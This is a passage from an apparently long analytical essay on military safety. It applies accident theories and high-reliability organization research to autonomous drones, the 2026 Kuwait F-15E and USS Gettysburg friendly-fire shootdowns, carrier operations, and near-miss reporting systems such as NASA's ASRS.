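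Real software has far more than one rule. If each side's drones can be in 1,000 relevant states, there are a million pairs of states, and neither side knows which states the other's drones can be in. This is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense, because the interactions are hidden from the people operating the drones. The coupling can also be tight, because each side can halt only its own drones.

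Secrecy makes the problem worse, but each side has a good reason for it. A country that published its drones' rules would help the other side avoid an accidental clash, but it would also show the other side how to exploit those rules. Asking the other side during a crisis may not help either. Scharre notes that Soviet leaders could have used the hotline to ask about the missiles on Petrov's screen, but an American denial would have meant little, because a country that had launched an attack would deny it too. There is also no outside authority that can stop the fighting. Stock markets have regulators, and after automated trading worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, they tried to ensure that they could halt trading.

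Human armies, too, have always interacted in ways that neither side planned, but people at a border post may have time to wonder whether the other side is confused, and they can ask for orders. Two countries could allow similar time by requiring their drones to pause before returning fire, but each would worry that the other might use the pause to shoot first.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on March 2 (11:03 p.m. Eastern time on March 1). CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

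"Air defenses" could mean ground-based missile batteries or fighters. According to press reports summarized in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, people familiar with the initial findings said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the pilot was reportedly responding to Iranian drones. If so, this was mainly a human error rather than one by an automated defense.

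No public official account settles the cause. In June, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) described the report of a single F/A-18 as uncorroborated. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire but gives no cause. On December 6, the Associated Press still attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

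The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger by the Day* describes it as highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times, especially at close range. It also mentions a fighter pilot's suggestion that the attack was deliberate, which it calls possible but hard to believe.

Three mistaken shots are less surprising if they came from one mistaken belief. If a pilot misidentifies a friendly aircraft 2 percent of the time, three independent mistakes in a row would happen about eight times in a million. But if the pilot decides once that a whole formation is hostile, the chance of attacking all three aircraft stays close to 2 percent. Each shot still gave the pilot another chance to notice the error, so a single mistaken belief makes such an accident more plausible but doesn't fully explain it.

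Iran was deliberately putting pressure on the region's defenses. RUSI, a London defense institute, reports that Iran combined drones, loitering munitions and missiles partly to overwhelm or "game" them, including in a strike on a command center in Kuwait. *Understanding the Third Gulf War* (2026), from the American research institute FPRI, stresses how crowded the sky was and notes that American and Israeli forces fly the same types of aircraft. It also raises the concern that nightly attacks on air bases were keeping American crews awake. Their fatigue could cause other mistakes, but it isn't evidence of how tired the Kuwaiti pilot was.

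Iranian pilots later claimed a more direct role. In a television interview on June 17, three masked men said they had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, from two old F-5 fighters, flying below 50 feet in radio silence. They said their raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es.

The Aviationist's *Report Claims Iranian F-5 Bombed U.S. Base in Kuwait* (2026) had already relayed an NBC News report, citing American officials, of a raid by an F-5. ASL19's *The Iranian F-5 Strike in Kuwait* (2026) objects that the officials were anonymous and that NBC provided no visual evidence, while some videos of the supposed raid were AI-generated fakes. CENTCOM's mention of attacks by Iranian aircraft gives the story some support, but the claim that the raid caused the shootdown is weaker because it comes from men with an obvious reason to boast. They also dated the raid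 to March 1, the second day of the war, so it may have ended well before the F-15Es went down.

A small raid could have this effect without touching any weapon. Suppose an aircraft looks hostile to a hurried pilot 90 percent of the time if it is an enemy and 2 percent of the time if it is friendly. When one aircraft in 1,000 is an enemy, an aircraft that looks hostile has only about a 4 percent chance of being an enemy. If a raid convinces the pilot that one in ten is an enemy, that chance will seem to be about 83 percent. The pilot is now much more likely to fire, even though the pilot's eyesight and equipment are no worse.

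On December 4, 2026, an American aircraft shot at an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The F-16's pilot ejected safely. The Pentagon now calls such events "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire. CENTCOM said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats in a "highly dynamic operating environment" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The Gettysburg's 2024 shootdown also happened while its crew was trying to intercept missiles.

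The pattern is suggestive but weak evidence, because air defenses do most of their shooting during attacks. To measure the effect of the pressure, investigators would need to compare how often crews correctly identified friendly aircraft during attacks and on quiet days.

### Whether people resist deception better

The loss of the F-15Es is a difficult case for the view that keeping a person in control protects against enemy pressure. Scharre accepts that people make mistakes but argues they are harder to hack than machines. A soldier ordered by radio to attack friendly forces would probably suspect a trick, and one who received the coordinates of his own base would assume an error.

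Programmers could easily make a weapon reject those coordinates too. People have a bigger advantage over software in situations nobody planned for. On April 17, 1999, during the war over Kosovo, an F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the weapon's camera picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed the outline of a church and no identifiable radar.

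The crew had a live picture and manual control, and the enemy was not overwhelming them with targets. An enemy who sends 30 drones at once takes away the time a crew needs to make such a correction. A human operator therefore protects well against false data but poorly against a fast attack, and an enemy can use both at once.

Enemy pressure may also make weapons safer, since a military that expects deception has a strong reason to make them robust. Feldman and colleagues recommend developing several different recognition models and rebuilding them regularly, so that an enemy who captures one weapon cannot rely on what they learn from it. Perrow thought that similar variety had protected the internet. Most personal computers ran Windows, but they had millions of different combinations of security software and network settings, so a single worm could not infect them all.

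This argument works best for faults that help the enemy win. Faults that mainly endanger bystanders may do a military little harm on the battlefield, so it has less reason to correct them. Enemy pressure can even make these faults worse, as when jamming leads a military to field drones that attack without approval.

### Analyzing accidents and attacks together

Safety engineers and security specialists have usually worked separately, and their recommendations can conflict. A command that grounds every drone protects people from a software fault, but an intruder who gains access to the command can ground the fleet during a battle. Security specialists want to fix a software vulnerability immediately, while safety engineers want to test each new version at length. Perrow saw a similar division in industry, where one expert estimated in 2008 that only about 100 people in the United States understood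 both industrial control systems and the office computers connected to them.

Nancy Leveson, one of the MIT engineers who criticized both accident theories, tries to combine the two kinds of analysis. In her essay for the Nautilus Institute, she credits conservative engineering with preventing false alarms in nuclear command from leading to a loss. She also recommends methods that engineer people, organizations and equipment as one system.

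Her own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the losses that engineers want to prevent. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to not give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for possible causes of each dangerous case. Leveson and William Young adapted the method to security by including deliberate causes in that search.

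The analysis of an armed drone might begin with permission to attack. Giving this permission is dangerous if the drone is over friendly troops but its computer places it over the enemy. A broken receiver or a false signal could cause this error. Engineers can require the drone to check its position against a second source without knowing which cause is more likely. This is an advantage because nobody has a good estimate of how often an enemy will succeed in sending a false signal.

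The method does not estimate how much safer the drone has become, so it cannot replace testing. Analysts, like testers, can miss causes they fail to imagine, and they cannot draw the enemy's half of the diagram.

They can still place limits on their own half. In the border example, country A could require a person's order before its drones use their targeting radars. The drones would then no longer trigger B's automatic fire during routine patrols, even if A never learned B's rule.

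## Aircraft carriers as a model of reliable operation

Requiring a person's order before a drone acts helps only if people notice mistakes and tell one another about them. The best-known evidence that a military organization can catch and report mistakes under pressure comes from American aircraft carriers. In the 1980s, researchers from the high-reliability school watched young and often inexperienced crews launch and land jets with remarkably few serious errors.

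In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report on two carriers, Carl Vinson and Enterprise. They followed the ships under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a new carrier, Theodore Roosevelt.

Researchers considered carriers a harder case than air traffic control, where controllers keep aircraft about five miles apart. A carrier crew lands jets on a short, moving runway while other jets refuel nearby with their engines running. Dulac and colleagues object that reliable organizations have usually loosened the coupling in their systems, but this objection is therefore weaker for carriers.

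### What the researchers saw

A jet landing on a carrier catches a cable stretched across the deck, and an engine below deck brakes the cable. For each landing, four teams in separate compartments set four of these engines by hand to suit the aircraft's weight. Setting an engine for too heavy an aircraft can tear the hook off the jet, and setting it for too light an aircraft can let the jet roll off the end of the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings, and two other stations repeat them.

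By April 1987, Enterprise had recorded 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of having lost an aircraft because of a wrong setting. The 3/n rule suggests a rate of such errors below about three in a million. Experienced sailors recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million. But the Navy did not record wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so these figures don't show whether the teams rarely made mistakes or the listeners caught many of them.

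The constant talk on several radio channels made little sense to an outsider. Experienced sailors listened for anything that departed from the expected routine, rather than following every word, and reacted to it almost at once.

The ship had a steep formal hierarchy, but flight operations did not follow it. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had a duty to stop operations immediately on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers did not punish a sailor who turned out to be wrong, and often publicly praised one who was right. Units planned the next day's flights mainly by arguing with one another, and a senior officer decided only if they could not agree.

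The turnover surprised the researchers most. Almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months, and half the officers changed every year. This caused confusion, but Rochlin and colleagues concluded that it also made the ship safer, because nearly everyone was teaching someone else and newcomers questioned established routines. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, carried their experience from ship to ship.

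Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, used flight decks to develop a theory of how crews work together. Each member does their own job, keeps in mind how it connects with everyone else's, and adjusts it to suit the whole. A sailor parking a jet, for example, would consider whether it might block the next landing. On this account, a crew whose members are all competent can still become unreliable if they stop paying attention to how their jobs fit together.

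### Objections to the carrier studies

The researchers did not compare the carriers with ships that had poor records, and those ships might have had the same habits. *Organizing for Reliability* also acknowledges that the original research covered only parts of larger organizations, and that these parts may not have been representative. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's tasks, which also include navigation and supply.

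The same book describes a gun drill in which one soldier performed a step nobody could explain, until a First World War veteran recognized that the soldier was holding the horses. Reliable organizations probably keep obsolete habits too, so a researcher who lists everything a good crew does can't tell from the list which practices prevent accidents.

Resources are another difficulty. Overlapping checks require extra people, and crews learn much of the work only at sea. Rochlin and colleagues saw one carrier's preparation cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This case is some of their best evidence that training matters, and it suggests that an armed force cannot copy the carriers' record cheaply. Rochlin and colleagues also warned that the Navy's "can-do" culture made it reluctant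 to admit that a unit was not ready.

The studies also describe carriers in peacetime. Rochlin and colleagues accepted that commanders would take more risks in wartime to get ships where they needed them.

### The Truman deployment

The deployment of the carrier Harry S. Truman and its strike group, the aircraft and escort ships that operate with it, was a harder test of the model. Between September 2024 and May 2025, they faced missiles and drones in the Red Sea from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The group once fought around the clock for 52 days, a Navy leader said in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

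The group lost three F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters in its four serious accidents, but nobody died. The table draws on the official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), and on press accounts of the full reports.

| Date | Accident | Direct cause | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 22, 2024 | The cruiser Gettysburg shot down one F/A-18 and narrowly missed another | Crew mistook them for missiles | Little joint training, weak backup, lack of cohesion |
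| February 12, 2025 | Truman and a merchant ship collided near Port Said, Egypt | Bridge team failed to steer safely past | Fatigue and a "just get it done" atmosphere |
| April 28, 2025 | An F/A-18 rolled out of the hangar as Truman turned to avoid a missile | Aircraft's brakes failed | Hangar crew had no warning of the turn |
| May 6, 2025 | An F/A-18 went into the sea after an arresting cable failed | Faulty shock absorber in the machinery | Poor maintenance, too few sailors, little training, fatigue |

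The May accident involved the same kind of equipment that had impressed the researchers in 1987. A washer was missing from the shock absorber, and the crew did not notice during maintenance or in checks that day, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* adds that many sailors understood little about how the gear worked, and that tired crews cut corners.

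This is consistent with the earlier record, which concerned engine settings rather than maintenance. The carriers' method of checking works best for errors that many people can see or hear. A dozen people might hear a wrong setting, but far fewer would ever look at a washer.

### How Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet

Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defense. It had the most advanced equipment of any cruiser in its class, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refueling ships had reduced a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

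Marine Corps Times gives times in Greenwich time, which is three hours behind local time. Truman launched its first strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. on December 21. Gettysburg's officers had not taken part in the planning, and some of those on watch did not know when the aircraft would return. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the ship was without Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions.

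The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defense. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to express concern.

Several other sources of information then became unreliable at about the same time. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working and the people on watch did not know it. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar. The watch was also changing. The crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, so they labeled two returning Super Hornets "unknown" and took them for anti-ship missiles.

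At 11:25 p.m., Gettysburg fired at the first jet. Its two crew members saw the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the ship fired at the second jet. That pilot accelerated and considered ejecting, but the missile's motor burned out and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The ship's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

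The strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of firing, the battle watch captain, who should have intervened, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

The long silence endangered the third jet and any other aircraft still approaching. It did not cause the first shot, and it made little difference to the second, which came about a minute later, because only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet.

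### Which theory the shootdown supports

This looks at first like one of Perrow's system accidents. The data link, IFF, two radars, a change of watch and a change of plan all affected what the crew knew. Each was manageable alone, but together they made two friendly aircraft look like missiles. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the group.

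But people already knew about many of the problems. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. If each failure lasted ten minutes and none overlapped, the ship would have been without some of this equipment for almost two hours a day. A failure was therefore quite likely to coincide with a battle sooner or later. Officials later said the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis, the combat system that Vincennes also carried. This fits Ding's argument that many accidents start with the developers.

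The investigators thought people in the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They blamed a lack of "forceful backup," the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone is making a mistake, and stepping in if necessary. They said the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* also reports that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

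If the investigators were right, the accident was avoidable and so falls outside Perrow's theory. But hindsight may have influenced their judgment. The necessary information was spread among many people, and perhaps none of them saw how it fit together.

The high-reliability school can explain the shootdown more easily, because Gettysburg lacked what Rochlin and colleagues had praised. The crew had trained too little with the rest of the group, and nobody effectively challenged the captain. Roberts (2003) had written in *HRO Has Prominent History* that a carrier group is reliable only if all its ships, including the cruisers, share information openly and let the people with the relevant knowledge decide.

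This explanation can also be too easy, because if every accident is taken only as proof that a ship was no longer highly reliable, no accident can count against the theory. Dietterich cites a report by Scharre that the Navy introduced high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. Gettysburg, also an Aegis cruiser, still shot down a friendly aircraft. Roberts said that the reliable culture of the American submarine Greeneville, which hit a Japanese fishing boat, disappeared "in a matter of hours." If a reliable culture can disappear that quickly, even an excellent past record is a poor guarantee of safe operation the next night.

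The deployment best supports a modest version of the high-reliability view. The practices seem to prevent accidents, but they need time, people and equipment, which a navy at war may not have. Perrow's account of organizational pressure helps explain why the practices weaken. A senior official said that 18,000 Navy positions at sea were unfilled when the investigations came out.

One deployment cannot show how often this happens. The Navy had 16 of its most serious class of aviation accident and 11 of the equivalent accidents at sea in fiscal 2026, the most in a decade (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*). These counts don't account for how much the Navy flew and sailed, and part of the increase may have come from more of both, because the United States fought Iran that year.

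### Uncrewed aircraft on the flight deck

The jet that Gettysburg shot down had been refueling other aircraft, a job the Navy plans to give to the MQ-25 Stingray, an uncrewed tanker. The Stingray is not an autonomous weapon, but operating it will show how well a carrier crew's habits of checking and speaking up work when an aircraft has nobody aboard.

The MQ-25A program had little carrier experience by late 2026. Satam (2026) reports in *U.S. Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight* that the production version made its second test flight that summer. The Navy ordered a first batch of three in September. In October the crew of the carrier Ronald Reagan controlled a Stingray more than 2,100 miles away, according to Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026). The aircraft had yet to undergo trials of precision landing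 and of flying in a carrier's airspace. Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* gives 2029 as the expected date for the first deliveries from the September order.

In July 2013 the X-47B, an uncrewed test jet, landed twice on the carrier George H. W. Bush. On another approach it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers and diverted to an airfield on shore. A machine can therefore break off an operation when it detects a problem, as long as its designers anticipated that kind of problem. A sailor can also stop operations because something looks wrong, without being able to say what.

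If the tanker over the Red Sea had been a Stingray, the first missile would not have endangered a crew, but nobody would have been in the cockpit to see the missile turn and warn the ship. An uncrewed aircraft would need sensors and software to do this, and its warning would have to travel over a data link that might be down.

### What autonomy does to reliable habits

Cross-checking on a carrier depends on people being able to hear one another work. Software usually goes from sensor data to a decision silently. Engineers could make it announce each step on the crew's radio channels, but this would help only if people could keep up. The crew of a busy carrier makes 600 to 1,000 engine settings in a day. A program that updates hundreds of tracks every second would produce far too many announcements for anyone to notice a wrong one.

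A deck sailor can use the right to stop operations because the danger is in view and everyone nearby will obey, but no one can use it on a fully autonomous weapon that is out of contact, even if the rules grant it. Weick wrote that the people who avoided accidents in carrier flight operations never got into anything without making sure they had a way out. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon that will be out of contact gives up that way out, except for any limits the designers have built in.

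Autonomy can both help and harm training. Software stays on the ship when sailors leave after 40 months, and engineers can copy an improvement to every aircraft. But a carrier also relies on sailors who have done several jobs and can take over in an emergency. If software does a job every day, fewer sailors will learn it well enough to take over when the software fails. In time, there may also be fewer experienced chief petty officers to teach the next crew.

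Much of a carrier crew's knowledge is also hard to give to a machine. In the 1980s the Navy tried to install a computer system called ZOG on Carl Vinson. To work as intended, it needed almost complete information about how the ship operated, but no single person had that information and much of it was unwritten. Rochlin and colleagues called this requirement nearly impossible to meet without a large special effort. A modern AI system could learn some of this knowledge from recordings of crews at work, but its operators might struggle to tell which of the crew's habits it had learned, including any that were obsolete or unsafe.

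Automation's clearest advantage is that software does not tire. It can monitor as reliably at the end of a night shift as at the beginning, and it could have compared Gettysburg's tracks with the flight plan for as long as the battle lasted. But fatigue will still affect the tasks that people perform. A Stingray will need the same arresting gear as a crewed jet, and tired sailors will still have to maintain it.

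Dietterich argues that people and AI must form a high-reliability organization together. The software would monitor itself, the crew and their surroundings for unusual behavior, and send each problem to the person best able to deal with it. For example, on Gettysburg, a simple program that alerted every new watch that IFF was not working would have corrected a false belief that contributed to the shootdown.

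He goes further and suggests that AI should monitor people for overconfidence and inattention and have the power to halt operations. Halting operations is more dangerous on a warship than in most workplaces. If the AI stopped all missile launches whenever an identification system failed, Gettysburg would have lost its main defense about 11 times a day. A narrower rule might be better, such as requiring a second officer to approve any shot at an "unknown" aircraft while IFF is down. Even that could use up valuable seconds if the aircraft turned out to be a missile.

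Dietterich also advises against using AI where the people around it cannot work reliably. His example is face recognition at 15 public events in South Wales, where the police found 234 wanted people but had 2,451 false alarms. Officers in a control room could check each match carefully. Dietterich doubts that any organization could make the same software safe on a body camera, because an officer confronting someone who might be armed could not check the match carefully.

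For weapons, this advice means judging the crew and the software together, under the conditions in which they will fight. Qualifying in training is not enough, because Gettysburg's watch team had trained and qualified in forceful backup before the deployment. A more realistic test would be to switch off the IFF of a tired crew that had recently joined a new group, without telling anyone, and see whether someone stopped the shot.

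## Learning from near-misses under military secrecy

A test of that kind deliberately creates a near-miss, an event that could have ended in an accident but did not. Armed forces also have many unplanned near-misses, and each might expose a fault before it kills anyone. Civil aviation has collected reports of such events for 50 years, and its methods provide a standard for judging how armed forces handle theirs.

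### Civil aviation's reporting system

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

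The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to pay for a confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA began running it in April 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that NASA ran it instead of the FAA because people would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

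Reporting is voluntary. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Flight attendants sent 1,302, and controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each sent more than 200.

Two rules protect people who report, which gives a pilot who makes an honest mistake a personal reason to report it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the agency from using a report in an enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine or suspend a person who reported it to NASA within ten days and meets certain conditions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists these conditions, including that the violation was inadvertent and that the person had no other violation in the previous five years.

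Two analysts, drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original report. If a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can correct it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA also publishes a newsletter and a searchable database, where crews can read about mistakes at other airlines.

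By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It cannot order anyone to act on the alerts, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The volume of reports is good evidence that people will admit mistakes when the rules protect them, but weaker evidence that the reports made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over those 50 years.

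### Where learning fails in armed forces

Sagan doubted that American nuclear commands had learned much from their close calls. The causes of an incident are often ambiguous, and the people who interpret it may have careers to protect. Those closest to it have reasons not to report it, and secrecy can keep the lesson from others with the same equipment. Sagan thought the politics of blame made learning very difficult, even though it was very important given the serious consequences of accidents.

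Learning from a near-miss takes four steps: someone reports the event, someone analyzes it, the right people hear about it, and someone corrects the fault. If each step works 80 percent of the time, about 41 percent of near-misses lead to a correction, and if each works half the time, the share falls to about 6 percent.

Whether people report near-misses depends on what happens to them when they do. The Navy removed Gettysburg's captain from command in January 2025, within weeks of the shootdown. That may have been justified, but a captain who narrowly avoids a similar accident has little reason to report it. The FAA's rules could be a model for a compromise, since they protect people who report near-misses but don't protect anyone after an accident.

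Military reports are also harder to anonymize. A report about an airliner's approach is one of thousands. If an air defense cruiser almost fires at a friendly jet in the Red Sea, the date and place will probably identify the ship even if an analyst removes every name.

Analysis of military accidents often goes no further than the crew. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes shootdown refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and to the operators' experience nearly 20 times, but it never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. One reason, Ding suggests in *Machine Failing*, is that military operators usually staff investigation boards and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

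Counting names is a crude way to judge an inquiry, but investigators who leave out the developer can't find out why RCA's managers refused their engineer's request for an altitude display. Managers on the next program may then reject a similar request for similar reasons.

A civilian accident shows that a wider inquiry can find causes beyond the operator's error. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, kept looking down, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) used 48 public documents to trace the other causes.

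The car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and lost her earlier path each time. When it recognized an emergency, it waited one second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator. Uber had no formal safety plan, and staff who saw a danger could not halt testing. An inquiry that blamed only the operator would have left these problems uncorrected.

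Armed forces sometimes know about a fault and still do not correct it, as happened with the Patriot's IFF before 2003. Air Force and Navy pilots feared the radars, but the Army operated them. Like the United crew in 1974, the pilots had a warning that people in another organization needed.

After the Patriot shootdowns, which killed three men, the Army Research Laboratory began a study of how alert the operators were. The study grew to cover 20 years of the system's development, and the researchers warned against blaming operators too much. A military inquiry can therefore look beyond the crew if it has enough time and a broad enough assignment.

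Marine Corps Times reports that IFF faults went essentially unaddressed for weeks before the Gettysburg shootdown, although each one was a warning. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units, so its lessons may have spread well within the service. But the Navy redacted many of the conclusions in the public version, including those about accountability.

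By then, the aircrew whom the Navy had nearly killed had told squadron mates what happened, and someone else had posted their accounts on social media. The investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent another such incident. Even if the Navy was working on corrections, it had not convinced them that it was.

### Mistaking luck for safety

People can fail to learn from a near-miss even when they know all about it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, although only luck had prevented a failure.

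In further experiments, participants who were told about earlier near-misses chose the riskier option more often than those who were not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the information made the same probability of failure feel less dangerous, without necessarily lowering people's estimate of that probability.

The way people describe a near-miss can reverse this effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied choices about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterward, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. An officer briefing a crew on the second Super Hornet could say that the pilot outran the missile, or that it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. Both are true,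 but the second is more likely to make the crew careful.

These experiments did not involve crews under attack, so the size of the effect in combat is unknown. Leaders may be able to influence the effect. Design World reports on a study of NASA in which people recognized more near-misses when leaders emphasized safety relative to goals such as efficiency. Crews may recognize fewer near-misses if their commanders mainly praise speed.

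### The evidence that disappears

Serious accidents are rare, so they provide little data. Suppose a force's autonomous weapons average one serious accident and 100 near-misses a year, both from the same causes, and a software update doubles the risk of both. The force would then average two accidents a year, but it would still have a 41 percent chance of having no more than one in the first year, and its commanders could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

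Near-misses would reveal the change much sooner if people reported them. The table assumes the events are independent. Its last column gives the chance that the count in the first year after the update is no higher than the old average.

| Evidence available | Yearly average before | Yearly average after | Chance that the year looks no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All near-misses | 100 | 200 | Practically zero |
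| 10 percent of near-misses | 10 | 20 | 1% |
| 5 percent of near-misses | 5 | 10 | 7% |
| 1 percent of near-misses | 1 | 2 | 41% |
| Accidents only | 1 | 2 | 41% |

Voluntary reports are better for finding causes than for measuring risk. A modest reporting rate is enough to detect a large change in risk, but only if the rate stays steady. If fear halves the share of near-misses that people report just as the risk doubles, the number of reports will stay the same. Reports can also increase much faster than risk. NASA received an average of about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, which doesn't mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous.

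Automatic records avoid part of this problem. A weapon could log every attack that a person canceled or the software broke off, whether or not anyone wanted to report it. But someone still has to read the logs. Such a log would also omit a case in which the software identified a friendly vehicle as an enemy with high confidence and didn't fire only because the launcher was out of missiles.

### What secrecy protects

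Armed forces have a good reason for secrecy that airlines lack. NASA can publish a report about a confusing taxiway because hardly anyone wants to exploit it. If an army announced that a certain radar echo makes its drones attack friendly trucks, an enemy could start producing that echo. An enemy might even be able to infer when a ship was vulnerable from a count of its identification friend or foe (IFF) failures.

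Secrecy can also encourage honesty. A sailor may speak more freely to an investigator if no newspaper or lawyer will ever see the statement.

The arguments for secrecy justify hiding a fault from the enemy, but not from another service's pilots or from engineers with security clearances who could correct it. A force could warn those people at once and publish the details after the repair. This is difficult when a repair takes years, and each additional person told increases the chance of a leak. That risk will often be worth taking if the fault could soon kill friendly crews.

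### Partial remedies

Industries with a long history of incident reporting have found ways around many obstacles to learning, according to ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015). Some of their methods have military versions.

The American armed forces can hold a safety investigation separately from the one that decides on blame. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the services may use their statements only to prevent accidents. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold such statements from companies that an injured pilot was suing. This confidentiality protects candor much as the FAA's rules do, but it can also keep a useful finding from people outside the service. A full investigation usually follows injury or expensive damage, so a near-miss that harms nobody may not get one.

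Independent boards whose members have security clearances could examine contractors and procurement officials as well as crews. The Navy at first blamed the crew of John S. McCain for its 2017 collision and dismissed the ship's top officers. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy later surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and announced it would add physical throttles.

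Outside auditors can find problems before an accident. The General Accounting Office finished its interviews for a review of Aegis testing four months before the Vincennes shootdown. The review, published three weeks after the shootdown, listed many weaknesses in the tests at RCA's site. Such auditors can recommend changes, but they depend on the military for access and on someone else to pay for repairs.

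Allies can help find faults because they use the same weapons in different ways. The best example is from 1991, when Israeli recordings revealed the Patriot's clock error. But Israel and the United States had a common enemy and an urgent reason to cooperate. An ally that had just shot down a partner's aircraft might be much less open.

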